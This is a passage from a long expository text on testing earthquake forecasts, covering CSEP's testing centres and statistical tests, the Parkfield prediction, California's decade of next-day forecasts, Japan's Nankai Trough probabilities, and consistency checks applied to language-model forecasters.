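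SCEC then started CSEP with money from the W. M. Keck Foundation, and the first centre opened in California in 2007. Others followed in New Zealand, Japan and Europe. The European centre, at ETH Zurich, received 18 five-year and ten-year forecasts for an Italian experiment that began on 1 August 2009 (*Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts*, 2010). By 2018, the four centres were testing more than 400 models and model versions.

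The people who run CSEP and the people who enter models belong to the same small community. Rhoades, Zhuang and Jackson, for example, all built models that CSEP tested and helped write the account by Schorlemmer and colleagues. The tests are independent only because the rules leave nobody any choices once an experiment has begun.

### What participants agree on in advance

Before an experiment starts, participants agree on the region, magnitudes, period, input data, source of ground truth and tests. The ground truth must come from an authoritative earthquake catalogue, and neither modellers nor testers may reinterpret it afterwards. A modeller therefore cannot dismiss an earthquake that counts against their forecast by arguing that it was too deep or that another agency gave it a lower magnitude.

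The Californian test region covers the state and a margin of about one degree around it. A grid divides it into 7,682 cells, each 0.1 degrees on a side, or roughly 11 kilometres by 9. Each cell has 51 magnitude bins. Fifty cover magnitudes 3.95 to 8.95 in steps of 0.1, and the last covers anything larger. A forecast gives the expected number of earthquakes down to a depth of 30 kilometres in each of the resulting 391,782 bins. About 600 such earthquakes in 11 years works out to an average of about 0.0000004 per bin per day.

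Modellers may not replace a forecast after its test starts, even to correct a mistake. In November 2006, one team found errors in a five-year forecast that had been running since January. The original stayed in the test, and the corrected version joined a new group of forecasts tested only on earthquakes from 12 November onwards.

The RELM rules let modellers leave out cells where their method did not apply. This meant they didn't have to make forecasts they didn't believe in, but it also left less evidence for judging their forecasts. Halfway through the experiment, eight of the twelve mainshock forecasts had been tested against only two earthquakes each.

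### From computer code to a daily forecast

The five-year forecasts were fixed tables, which a centre only has to store. A model that issues a new forecast every day is harder to keep fixed, because modellers who ran it themselves could adjust it during the test. CSEP therefore requires them to hand over the code. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Californian centre handled 25 such models.

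The centre had three identical machines. Staff first installed a model on the development machine and checked that it reproduced the modellers' own forecasts within a small tolerance. They then moved the code to a second machine, where automatic tests compared its output with the expected results over weeks or months. Only models that passed moved to the third machine, which issued the official forecasts.

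From then on, the modellers took no part. Each forecast covered 24 hours from midnight, Universal Time. The centre gave every model the same catalogue of earthquakes up to that midnight, ran the code, and archived the forecasts and inputs so that anyone could repeat the calculation. Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026) count 27 models and 51,625 daily forecasts between August 2007 and August 2018 in *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*.

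The midnight rule treats all models alike, but it makes them seem slower to respond than they are. If a large earthquake strikes at one in the morning, the models cannot respond to it until the following midnight, so the centre scores forecasts made before the earthquake against 23 hours of aftershocks. Bayona and colleagues suggest issuing a new forecast as soon as a moderate or large earthquake occurs.

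New earthquakes changed the forecasts every day, but the models' parameters never changed. The longest-running version of ETAS was still issuing forecasts in 2018 with parameters fitted to earthquakes from 1898 to 1984. Freezing the parameters means the whole record tests one model, but it may understate what the same method could achieve with recent data. Bayona and colleagues recommend more regular updates. Modellers could provide these without using hindsight by submitting code that refits the model on a fixed schedule, much as the Chinese researchers refitted ETAS every month in their replay.

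### The tests on a map of four cells

Suppose a region has only four cells. A candidate model and a reference model each forecast how many earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more will strike next year, and two then occur.

| Cell | Candidate's forecast | Reference forecast | Earthquakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

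The number test compares the forecast and observed totals. CSEP's original version assumes a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of ω earthquakes is λ^ω e^(−λ)/ω! when the forecast total is λ. For a forecast total of 2, the probability is 13.5 per cent for no earthquakes and 1.7 per cent for six or more. A model fails if the observed number lies in the highest or lowest 2.5 per cent of the distribution, so the candidate would pass with zero to five earthquakes.

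The spatial test checks where the earthquakes struck, regardless of how many there were. The candidate places 50 per cent of its earthquakes in cell A, 30 per cent in B, 15 per cent in C and 5 per cent in D. Two earthquakes can fall into these cells in ten combinations. The tester adds up the probabilities of all combinations that are no more likely than the observed one, and the candidate fails if the sum is below 5 per cent. Here one earthquake struck A and the other struck B, which is the most likely combination at 30 per cent, so the sum is 100 per cent. If they had struck C and D, the sum would have been 1.75 per cent and the candidate would have failed. Real maps have too many combinations to list, so testers estimate the sum from 10,000 simulated sets of earthquakes.

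The magnitude test works in the same way but ignores location. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law with b = 1, nine in ten earthquakes above magnitude 4 are smaller than magnitude 5. If two earthquakes occurred, it would be unremarkable for one of them to exceed magnitude 5. The model would fail if both did, because the probability of that is only 1 per cent.

Measurement errors can affect all three tests, since an earthquake recorded near a boundary may belong in the next cell or magnitude bin. The RELM rules allowed for this by repeating the tests on 1,000 copies of the catalogue, with each location and magnitude shifted by a plausible error.

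Passing these tests is a modest achievement, since even the reference model, which gives every cell the same rate, passes the number and spatial tests. Serafini and colleagues warn against using consistency tests to rank models. Repeating the tests over many days is more informative, because it shows whether a model's spatial forecasts are calibrated. If a model is right, the sum from the spatial test should be below 10 per cent on about a tenth of the days with earthquakes, below 20 per cent on a fifth, and so on. Too many low values suggest that the model concentrates its forecasts too narrowly or in the wrong places, while too few suggest that it spreads them too widely.

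To find out which model is better, CSEP calculates the information gain per earthquake:

Information gain = (1/N) × [Σ ln(λ(candidate)/λ(reference)) − (total(candidate) − total(reference))]

The sum runs over the N observed earthquakes and uses each model's rate in the cell where the earthquake struck. In the example, the gain is (ln 2 + ln 1.2)/2, or about 0.44. The second part of the formula prevents a model from improving its score by raising all its rates. Doubling the candidate's rates everywhere would add 0.69 per earthquake to the first part, but the second part would subtract 1 because the forecast total would rise from two earthquakes to four. Unlike the parimutuel score, the formula therefore gives modellers no reason to submit rates that differ from their model's own.

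If the second earthquake had struck D instead of B, the information gain would have been −0.46, but the candidate would still have passed the spatial test. One earthquake can therefore reverse the models' ranking when the record is short. CSEP guards against this with a t-test on the average difference between the models' scores, but two earthquakes are far too few for the test to distinguish these models.

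### Why the Poisson range is too narrow

A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean. Earthquake counts would fit this if earthquakes occurred independently, but clustering makes their variance much larger. Between 1932 and mid-2004, the Californian test region averaged 15.45 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more per two-and-a-half-year period. A Poisson distribution with that mean has a standard deviation of 3.9, while the actual standard deviation was about 10. A forecaster who knew the long-run rate exactly would have failed the number test far more often than the intended one time in twenty.

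CSEP later added a number test based on the negative binomial distribution, which has a second parameter to allow for extra variance. If the variance is five times the mean, the four-cell forecast of two earthquakes is compatible with 0 to 11 earthquakes instead of 0 to 5. Bayona and colleagues took the mean from each model and the variance from the historical catalogue, which raised the number of Californian models that passed from 2 to 20 out of 21. The wider range is more realistic, but it came from the testers rather than the modellers' forecasts, so these passes are partly evidence about the testers' assumption. The wider range also allows more poor models to pass.

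Clusters also distort the tests of location. Suppose that cell D, where the candidate expected 0.1 earthquakes and the reference model 0.5, has one earthquake and four aftershocks. Under the Poisson assumption, the candidate's log score for that cell is 7.6 points lower than the reference model's. CSEP's newer binary score counts only whether a cell had any earthquakes, which has a probability of 1 − e^(−λ) if a model expects λ earthquakes. This reduces the difference to 1.4, so a single sequence is less likely to decide a whole experiment. However, the binary score doesn't reward a model for forecasting how many aftershocks would follow.

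A better solution is to let the forecaster state the whole distribution, as *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) argues. Simulated catalogues make this possible. The forecast consists of thousands of simulated lists of earthquakes, each giving times, locations and magnitudes, as *A combining earthquake forecasting model between deep learning and Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence* (2023) sets out formally. For the number test, the tester counts the earthquakes in every list and checks where the real count falls among those counts. Similar comparisons test the locations and magnitudes, and a fourth test, the pseudo-likelihood test, combines the number of earthquakes with their locations.

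Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 simulated years contain one earthquake and the other 1,000 contain 11. The average is two a year, so a gridded forecast would show the same total for this region as for one that reliably has two earthquakes every year. The simulations preserve the difference, and a year with 11 earthquakes would be consistent with them. If a model wrongly assumes that earthquakes are independent, its simulations will cover too narrow a range of earthquake counts, and the resulting failure is the modeller's fault rather than the tester's.

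Simulated catalogues take more computing, and the researchers in China found that even 100,000 of them may contain nothing as extreme as the real outcome. Models can also be tested only on the quantities they simulate. Stockman and colleagues could apply the magnitude test only to ETAS, because the neural models did not forecast magnitudes.

### Ten years on one server

The Californian centre ran all its official forecasts and tests on a single server at the University of Southern California. In their October 2017 slides, *CSEP 2.0*, Maechling, Silva and colleagues reported that the server was reaching its limits. Each day's work had to finish within 24 hours, and the archive had grown to 10 terabytes. Since a software release in November 2016, the archives for 4 of the 19 groups of forecasts had been incomplete. Staff could recompute the missing forecasts only when the server was free, and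 expected this to take months.

A recomputed forecast can still count as prospective if it uses the code and input data that the centre would have used on the day. But Bayona and colleagues report in their supplementary material that processing failures permanently destroyed some forecasts, especially from 2016 onwards. In Serafini and colleagues' published database, the longest-running version of ETAS has no missing days, and no model is missing more than 23 days.

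These gaps are small compared with the length of the record, but most of the evidence about a model comes from a few active days. Two models can be compared only on days for which both forecasts exist. If heavy aftershock activity made a program more likely to crash, the missing days would also be the most informative, and models that perform badly after large earthquakes would look better than they are.

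The archive also contained duplicates. Three models each had two different forecasts for one date, and a fourth had them for two dates. Serafini and colleagues compared the duplicates with the forecasts for neighbouring days and, where neither looked more plausible, kept the more recent file. Five duplicates among more than 50,000 forecasts can hardly change the results, but the researchers had to choose between them years after the earthquakes, and the rules were meant to prevent such late choices.

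The original version of STEP, an aftershock model, was written in the commercial language Matlab and stopped running in January 2013 because of a software licensing problem. The centre had already installed a Java version, which had been issuing forecasts since September 2010. The Java version covered a smaller area than the full test region, so an assessor cannot simply join the two records.

Such interruptions matter more as the forecast horizon lengthens. Schorlemmer and colleagues consider it impractical to wait fifty years to evaluate a fifty-year model. They suggest testing the model's components separately, or reformulating it so that it forecasts something observable sooner. Anyone who did wait would need to keep the code, data and agreed rules usable through several generations of computers and staff.

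### From a centre to open software

The Californian models stopped issuing forecasts in August 2018. Maechling (2024), in *Sustainable Computing for Earthquake Forecast Testing Centers*, lists the difficulty of maintaining servers and storage among the main lessons, and expects future centres to rely on public code repositories, permanent data archives and rented computing. Iturrieta, Savran and colleagues (2026), in *floatCSEP*, explain that the old software also made experiments hard for outsiders to repeat, because it tied the data to local hardware and often required advanced technical skills.

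CSEP's developers released the tests as a free Python package, pyCSEP, so researchers can now run on their own computers the tests that once required a centre. *pyCSEP* (Savran, Werner and colleagues, 2022) presents the package as a way to make evaluation part of model development. The package accepts both gridded forecasts and simulated catalogues, and SCEC's *Extending pyCSEP* (2023) describes the later addition of tests that do not assume a Poisson distribution. The package evaluates forecasts but does not produce them, so someone still has to run the models, collect the earthquake data and keep the records.

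A second program, floatCSEP, does that work. The organisers of an experiment write a short text file that lists the region, period, models, data and tests. The program puts each model in a container, which packages the model's code with the exact versions of the other software it needs. It then generates the forecasts, tests them and writes a report. One command produces every forecast missing since the last run, and another repeats a finished experiment and compares the new results with the old. The CSEP community plans to use floatCSEP for its new official experiments.

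Containers should make it easier to run an old model years later, although a model like STEP would still need a valid Matlab licence. The centre still has to control who can change what, and when. If a researcher used floatCSEP in December to generate daily forecasts for that whole year, the forecasts would count as prospective only if the code and parameters had been fixed before January. A dated deposit in a public archive can prove that they were, but the researcher could still deposit ten versions and publicise only the most successful, so an official experiment also needs a public list of every model that entered.

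The new software also leaves open the statistical problem of how to evaluate overlapping forecasts as a whole, which Iturrieta and colleagues describe as unsolved. Many public forecasting systems issue a forecast for the coming week and update it every day, so a single earthquake can fall within seven forecasts. The old Californian experiment avoided the overlap by ending each forecast before the next began.

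## What have the earthquake tests shown?

In 1985, two decades before the Californian experiments began, American seismologists published a long-range forecast for a single earthquake. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck the San Andreas fault near Parkfield, California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The average interval was 21.9 years, so the next one seemed nearly due.

### One earthquake at Parkfield

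Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, treated these earthquakes as repeats of one "characteristic" event. In their model, stress builds up at a constant rate, and the fault must break when the stress reaches a fixed limit. Another shock could trigger the earthquake early, but it could not come late. The 1934 earthquake came a decade ahead of the pattern, so they explained it as an early failure and left it out when they fitted a straight line to the other dates. The line put the nth earthquake at 1836.2 + 21.7n. This gave the start of 1988 for the seventh, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.2 years either way.

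The Parkfield prediction was the first that a national council for evaluating earthquake predictions had approved, according to USGS's *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (1993). Scientists installed a dense network of instruments around the town to record any warning signs. The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than 11 years after the predicted interval ended, and without obvious precursors.

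Leaving out the 1934 earthquake had made the prediction interval much too narrow. With it included, the five gaps between earthquakes ranged from 12 to 32 years. If the gaps were independent draws from a normal distribution, the usual 95 per cent range for the next earthquake would have extended to about 2010. A year after the deadline passed, USGS's *The earthquake prediction experiment at Parkfield, California* (1994) described the studies behind the original 95 per cent figure as apparently "over-simplified".

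A single outcome can be strong evidence against a confident forecast. A rival forecaster who assumed that these earthquakes strike at random, once every 21.9 years on average, would have given about a 29 per cent chance of one between August 1985 and the end of 1992. None came. That outcome had a probability of 71 per cent under the rival's forecast and 5 per cent under the official one, a likelihood ratio of about 14 in the rival's favour. If an earthquake had come on time, the ratio would have been only about 3 in favour of the official forecast, because an earthquake in that period was fairly likely even with random timing.

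Seismologists still disagreed about how to grade the forecast. The California Integrated Seismic Network says on its page *Comparison with the forecast* that the 2004 earthquake fulfilled some elements of it. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, consider it a failure. They argue that the earthquake came late and differed in character from the one predicted, and that the forecast was too vague in several respects to count as a prediction. They also warn that later versions of the characteristic-earthquake model have more adjustable parameters, which makes them harder to prove wrong.

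### The 2006–2010 experiment in California

The RELM experiment tested many forecasts for a whole region, rather than one forecast for one fault. The official evaluation, *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I* (Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues, 2013), covered 17 forecasts (19 in other accounts) and 31 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more. The HKJ model, which smooths the locations of small earthquakes since 1981, came first whether or not the evaluators included aftershocks. SCEC's *Final Evaluation of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models Experiment* reports that forecasts based on GPS measurements showed some skill, while a simulator based on the physics of faults did poorly.

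Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer (2017), in *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California*, tested the same forecasts on the next five years. They considered only mainshocks, 17 in the first period and 12 in the second. HKJ forecast too many mainshocks for the second period and failed the number test, as did most of the others. Eleven of the RELM forecasts overpredicted in the second period, compared with four in the first.

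Two official USGS models passed every consistency test in both five-year periods. But when Strader and colleagues tested them against the 179 mainshocks in the 40 years from 1967 to 2006, both models forecast too few. That test should have been easy to pass, because it was retrospective and used the kind of data the models were built on. Five years may therefore be too short to show whether a model has the long-term rate right.

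HKJ did better at forecasting where earthquakes would strike. It passed the spatial test in all the periods and significantly outperformed the main USGS model in every period except the second five years, which had only 12 earthquakes for the comparison. Another forecast illustrates the risk of being too specific. It concentrated its expected earthquakes in small areas and failed the spatial test in every period. Over the ten years, it had the best score of any forecast at 8 of the 29 earthquake locations and the worst at 11.

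HKJ also came first among five models that Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2023) later tested on 38 Californian earthquakes from 2014 to 2021, in *Are Regionally Calibrated Seismicity Models More Informative than Global Models?*. Its information gain over the runner-up, the global model GEAR1, was about 1.0 per earthquake, meaning that it forecast a rate roughly 2.7 times as high where the earthquakes struck. The test included the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake of 2019. HKJ's makers had fixed the model more than a decade earlier, so hindsight cannot explain its record.

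The same paper shows how unstable rankings are when earthquakes are scarcer. In Italy, the best models from 2009 to 2014 were not the best from 2014 to 2021, mainly because a single sequence in 2012 supplied 11 target earthquakes to the first test. The second test had only 11 in total.

### More than 50,000 next-day forecasts

The Californian centre's archive of next-day forecasts provides far more evidence. In an August 2026 paper in *Nature Communications*, Bayona and colleagues compared all 51,625 forecasts, from 27 models, with the region's 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more between August 2007 and August 2018. The main results cover the 21 models that forecast earthquakes of that size. These models include versions of ETAS and STEP, the main types of model used for official aftershock forecasts in Italy, New Zealand and the United States.

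The study first compared the total number of earthquakes each model forecast with the number that occurred while it was running. Nine of the 21 models came within 20 per cent of the actual number. The table shows three of them, with the approximate range that the Poisson number test allows.

| Model | Earthquakes forecast | Poisson range | Earthquakes observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEP, Java version | 254 | 223–285 | 246 |
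| STEP, original version | 398 | 359–437 | 332 |
| ETAS, longest-running version | 678 | 627–729 | 579 |

Only the first of these passed. The ETAS version forecast 17 per cent too many earthquakes over 11 years and failed. The Poisson test becomes stricter as the record grows, because the range of counts it accepts widens only with the square root of the total. To pass, a model that forecasts 678 earthquakes has to be right to within about 7.5 per cent.

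### Two passes or twenty

On the same forecasts and earthquakes, only 2 of the 21 models passed the Poisson number test, but 20 passed the negative binomial version.

The wider range is fairer because a next-day model's errors cluster. In August 2012, a swarm near the town of Brawley produced nine earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more in one day, before any model could be updated. The Poisson test treats these as nine independent events, although they had a common cause. If earthquakes came in independent groups of four, the variance of the total would be four times the mean. The range for the ETAS version in the table would then be about 576 to 780, and the observed total of 579 would just pass.

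In the negative binomial distribution, the variance is the mean divided by a parameter ν between 0 and 1. A value of 0.25 makes the variance four times the mean, as in the example, while values close to 1 give nearly the same result as the Poisson distribution.

But the wider range is also easier to pass. One model overestimated the number of earthquakes by about 44 per cent and still got the verdict "consistent", as did the Java version of STEP, which was within 3 per cent. The only model to fail had forecast far too few of the 510 earthquakes that occurred while it was running.

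The researchers' range is probably too wide for this kind of forecast. They estimated the variance from how much earthquake totals had differed between past periods of similar length. Much of that variation comes from aftershocks, and a next-day model can raise its forecast for those from the second day of a sequence. The range should allow only for variation that the model could not have predicted from the data available at midnight, so a fair range would lie somewhere between the two ranges. The variance is also uncertain, because a catalogue that starts in 1932 contains only about seven separate 11-year periods.

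The choice of test changed the study's headline result. The preprint *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* reported in its abstract that about a quarter of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, while the published abstract gives about 95 per cent. A quarter of the 21 models is about five, which matches neither the 2 passes nor the 20, and the preprint's abstract does not specify the test. Its figures for locations and magnitudes are the same as the published ones. The percentage errors are a better guide to the models' accuracy than either headline figure.

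### Locations and magnitudes

Fifteen of the 21 models passed the test of how well they forecast earthquake locations. This test used the binary score, so repeated earthquakes in the same cell cannot explain the six failures. Of the two oldest models, the longest-running version of ETAS spread its forecasts too widely, while the original STEP concentrated them in a few cells and gave too little probability to the surrounding area. After the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake, the observed locations fitted STEP's forecast worse than almost all the sets of locations simulated from it.

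The best spatial forecasts came from models that smooth over short distances where past earthquakes are dense and over longer distances where they are sparse. Two versions of ETAS differed only in how widely they spread their forecasts, and the one with the narrower spread did significantly better between 2013 and 2016, which supports finer smoothing.

All 21 models passed CSEP's magnitude test. A second, more sensitive test rejected only the Java version of STEP, which had forecast too many earthquakes between magnitudes 6 and 7. No earthquakes that large struck the model's region while it was running.

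A model could pass these tests easily and still be badly wrong about magnitude 8 earthquakes. Most of the models draw magnitudes from some form of the Gutenberg–Richter law, and nearly all the data come from its lower end. With b equal to 1, a sample of 597 earthquakes above magnitude 3.95 should contain about 60 above 4.95, six above 5.95 and fewer than one above 6.95.

### Information gain over a map that never changes

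Bayona and colleagues then compared the models with HKJ, whose forecast is the same every day. They rescaled each forecast to match the number of places where earthquakes occurred, so the gain reflects the predicted locations and sizes of earthquakes, but not the predicted number. They divided the record into six periods because the set of models changed over the years.

| Period | Earthquakes | Cells with earthquakes | Highest gain over HKJ, per cell |
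|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2007 – Jan 2009 | 69 | 47 | 1.25 (STEP) |
| Jan 2009 – Sep 2010 | 214 | 89 | 5.85 (STEP and ETAS) |
| Sep 2010 – Jul 2012 | 81 | 58 | 2.12 (STEP, Java version) |
| Jul 2012 – Oct 2012 | 27 | 15 | 0.81 (STEP) |
| Jan 2013 – Jul 2016 | 131 | 81 | 4.16 (ETAS combined with a kernel model) |
| Oct 2016 – Aug 2018 | 38 | 33 | 1.91 (ETAS with a varying background rate) |

(The third row's gain comes from the Java version's smaller region, which had 72 of the 81 earthquakes.)

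A gain of 5.85 means the model put roughly 350 times as large a share of its forecast in the right places as HKJ did. The period with that gain included the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake and its aftershocks. Any model that moves its forecast to the site of a large earthquake will easily beat a fixed map during the aftershocks, so the gains depend heavily on how many aftershocks a period contained. In the short period dominated by the Brawley swarm, even the best gain was not statistically significant.

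Comparing models within one period is more informative because they were tested on the same earthquakes. In the last two periods, the newest models generally did best and the older ones tended to do worst. Bayona and colleagues interpret this as progress in forecasting, though they note that the newer models may also have benefited from better measurements after California's seismic network expanded. Models fitted to smaller earthquakes did slightly better than their counterparts fitted to larger ones, but in the preprint's supplementary material, Bayona and colleagues describe those gains as insignificant.

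The tests have not settled whether ETAS or STEP forecasts better. *Evaluation of ETAS and STEP Forecasting Models for California Seismicity* (2025) compared their next-day forecasts from 2013 to 2017 using different statistical measures and found the two very close, with STEP slightly ahead on most measures. Earlier analyses had favoured ETAS.

### Failures on the days that mattered

Every available model forecast too few earthquakes on the days when four major sequences began: those of the magnitude 6.5 Ferndale and 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquakes in 2010, the Brawley swarm in 2012 and the magnitude 6.8 Mendocino earthquake in 2014. This is the study's most important result for someone hoping for a warning, but it is weaker as a test of the models, because selecting days by their outcomes can make even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look bad.

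The days after a large earthquake are a better test, because the models have the mainshock in their data. More than 80 per cent of the models adequately forecast the daily counts over the two weeks after the Ferndale and Mendocino earthquakes. The same was true after the Brawley swarm, mostly because few further earthquakes of that size occurred. But after El Mayor–Cucapah, the models continued to forecast too few earthquakes for the first two days.

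Bayona and colleagues conclude that this sequence was unusually productive. Most of the models used an average number of aftershocks for a given magnitude, but real sequences vary widely around that average. The magnitude 6.0 South Napa earthquake of 2014 triggered no aftershocks of magnitude 3.95 or more. In New Zealand, ETAS and STEP forecast significantly too many earthquakes in the three months after the magnitude 7.8 Kaikōura earthquake of 2016.

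There is very little evidence about larger earthquakes. Six of the 27 models forecast only earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more. The supplementary material compares these models on seven earthquakes in one period and six in another, and those six earthquakes occurred in only four cells. It takes about 15 events on average to collect good evidence against a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two, so these comparisons can reveal only gross errors.

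The experiment contained one gross error. A model called KJ-SMOOTHING-V1 should have forecast about 0.00000035 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more per square kilometre per day, according to its published description. The rate in its forecast files was about 0.0016, roughly 4,600 times as high. At that rate, the test region would have more than a thousand such earthquakes every day.

Bayona and colleagues recommend a review of the code. The result is therefore evidence against the program the centre ran, but provides almost no evidence about the scientific idea behind it. The centre had checked new models by comparing their output with sample forecasts from the modellers, which would not reveal a mistake already in the samples. Comparing one day's total forecast with the historical average would have exposed the problem immediately.

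### Thirty-year odds of a great earthquake

Success with next-day forecasts of small earthquakes does not show whether thirty-year forecasts of great earthquakes are accurate. Next-day models do well mainly because they account for where earthquakes are common and how aftershocks die away. A thirty-year forecast for a major fault depends on how often that fault breaks and how long ago it last did, which hardly affect the next day's small earthquakes.

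South-east of Parkfield, a locked section of the San Andreas fault last broke in 1857, in an earthquake much larger than Parkfield's. Bakun and Lindh noted that this section produces very few small earthquakes and apparently breaks only in earthquakes above magnitude 7. HKJ uses small earthquakes to estimate the danger of large ones, and Strader and colleagues point out that its data contained no small earthquakes on the San Andreas that would justify a high probability of a large one. Measurements of the fault's movement and geological traces of past earthquakes do suggest a high probability. California's best-tested model could therefore be most misleading about one of the state's most dangerous faults, and its test results since 2006 would not reveal the problem.

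Japan faces this problem at the Nankai Trough, an undersea trench off its southern coast that has produced at least nine great earthquakes since 684, most recently in the 1940s. Until 26 September 2025, the government's Earthquake Research Committee put the probability of a magnitude 8 to 9 earthquake there within thirty years at about 80 per cent. It now gives two ranges, 60 to 90 per cent or higher and 20 to 50 per cent. Each is a 70 per cent credible interval, so even if the model behind it is right, there is a 30 per cent chance that the probability lies outside the range.

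The official summary, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (2025), explains why the two ranges differ. The lower range comes from a model that uses only the dates of six earthquakes since 1361, which came about 117 years apart on average. This model assumes that strain builds up somewhat irregularly and falls to the same level after every earthquake. The higher range comes from a model that assumes a larger slip releases more strain and so delays the next earthquake for longer. It estimates the slip from historical records of how far the ground rose at the port of Murotsu.

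Those records cover only three earthquakes. The ground rose by about 1.83 metres in 1707, and the next earthquake came 147 years later. It rose by about 1.13 metres in 1854, and the next came 91 years later. Both waits were about 80 years per metre of uplift. At that rate, the rise of 1.02 metres in 1946 would imply a wait of about 82 years, until roughly 2028. The committee's calculation is more elaborate and allows for random variation. But the first two measurements are uncertain by about half a metre each, so the ground may not have risen more in 1707 than in 1854. Bakun and Lindh had already rejected a model of this kind at Parkfield, because earthquakes with similar slip had been followed by waits of 12 and 32 years.

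The committee says science cannot establish which model is better, but it advises officials who need a number to emphasise the higher range, on the principle of acting when in doubt. *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), an article from Japan's science and technology agency, JST, describes this as a recommendation for disaster prevention and warns readers not to merge the ranges into "20 to 90 per cent". Emphasising the higher range may be sensible policy, but it makes the lower one easy to overlook. In July 2026, the South China Morning Post's *Tsunami from Japan megaquake could destroy 2 million cars* (2026) gave the government's probability as 60 to 90 per cent or higher.

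Waiting for the outcome will not settle the matter either. An assessor cannot score a range, and would first have to turn each one into a single probability, say 75 and 35 per cent. The likelihood ratio would then be about 2.1 in favour of the higher forecast if the earthquake struck within thirty years, and 2.6 in favour of the lower one if it did not. Both are far below the ratio of 14 that Parkfield produced in under eight years.

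Annual updates add little evidence and could mislead. The probability keeps rising until the earthquake occurs, as Jiji Press' *Megaquake Probability Off Nemuro Rises to around 90 Pct* (2026) explains about a similar forecast for northern Japan. The last figure before a great earthquake will therefore usually be the model's highest, and will look impressive afterwards. A fair assessment would also include the earlier figures, such as the 60 to 70 per cent that the committee gave for the Nankai Trough in 2013.

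The committee uses the model behind the lower range for most other undersea trenches around Japan, so an assessor could gradually test it by pooling earthquakes from those trenches. The committee applies the model based on ground uplift only to the Nankai Trough, so that model's next test will come with the next great earthquake there.

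## What can be scored before the outcome is known?

The next great Nankai earthquake may be decades away, but Japanese officials need a probability for it now. Until it strikes, an assessor can compare a forecast with the forecaster's other forecasts, related events that resolve sooner, other forecasters' judgments, or physical traces of earlier events. Each comparison can substitute for ground truth only if some assumption holds.

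### Logical consistency

If a region has a steady 1 per cent chance of a strong earthquake each year, the chance of at least one in thirty years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. If a model gives that steady annual chance but 10 per cent for the whole period, its forecasts are inconsistent, and an assessor can see this at once. But forecasts of 1 per cent for next year and 10 per cent for thirty years can be consistent if the risk falls in later years. The thirty-year probability then only has to be at least as high as the one-year probability.

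*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures a contradiction by the profit a gambler could make from it. Suppose a model gives a 10 per cent chance that a region's next strong earthquake will come in 2027–2041, 10 per cent for 2042–2056, and 26 per cent for 2027–2056 as a whole. A gambler buys a ticket on each of the first two events for 0.10 and sells a ticket on the third for 0.26. Each ticket pays 1 if its event happens, so the payouts always cancel and the gambler keeps 0.06, or 0.02 per ticket. De Finetti proved that such a guaranteed profit, called a Dutch book, exists exactly when the probabilities contradict one another.

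Moving each forecast by two points, to 12, 12 and 24 per cent, removes the contradiction and lowers the sum of the three Brier scores by 0.0012, whatever happens. Individual forecasts can still get worse, as the third did if 26 per cent was right. Logic alone cannot determine whether the model should have raised the first two forecasts or lowered the third.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether models that contradict themselves more forecast less accurately. They ran ten kinds of check on eight language models, some with several prompting methods, and compared the results with Brier scores on 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 questions generated from news articles. The table shows the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score for some of the checks. A positive number means that more consistent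 forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Requirement | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The 0.92 figure is the highest of ten, so luck may have inflated it, although the same check also did well on the news questions. With a second measure of inconsistency, the overall correlations were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66. For comparison, the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. Paleka and his co-authors accept that part of the relationship arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

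Andrews and Sarkar found a closer relationship on a narrower task. They asked 15 models about 14 related events, all concerning a share's next-day return, with each question in a separate session. The models' rankings by guaranteed profit and by Brier score largely agreed (rank correlation 0.91). Profits varied about a hundredfold, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so the researchers could distinguish 101 of the 105 pairs of models by consistency but only 32 by accuracy.

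Consistency checks therefore quickly identify careless forecasters, but passing them is much weaker evidence that a particular forecast is right. A model that gives an earthquake 0.1 per cent a year and 3 per cent over thirty years is consistent even if the true rate is thirty times higher. A forecaster that answers 50 per cent to everything passes seven of the ten checks. Consistency also depends on wording. Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in a prompt could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold.

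Making a forecaster more consistent does not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues removed contradictions from one model's forecasts. This improved its results on the consistency checks they had used, but not reliably on other checks or on Brier score. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several corrections to forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could search for news.

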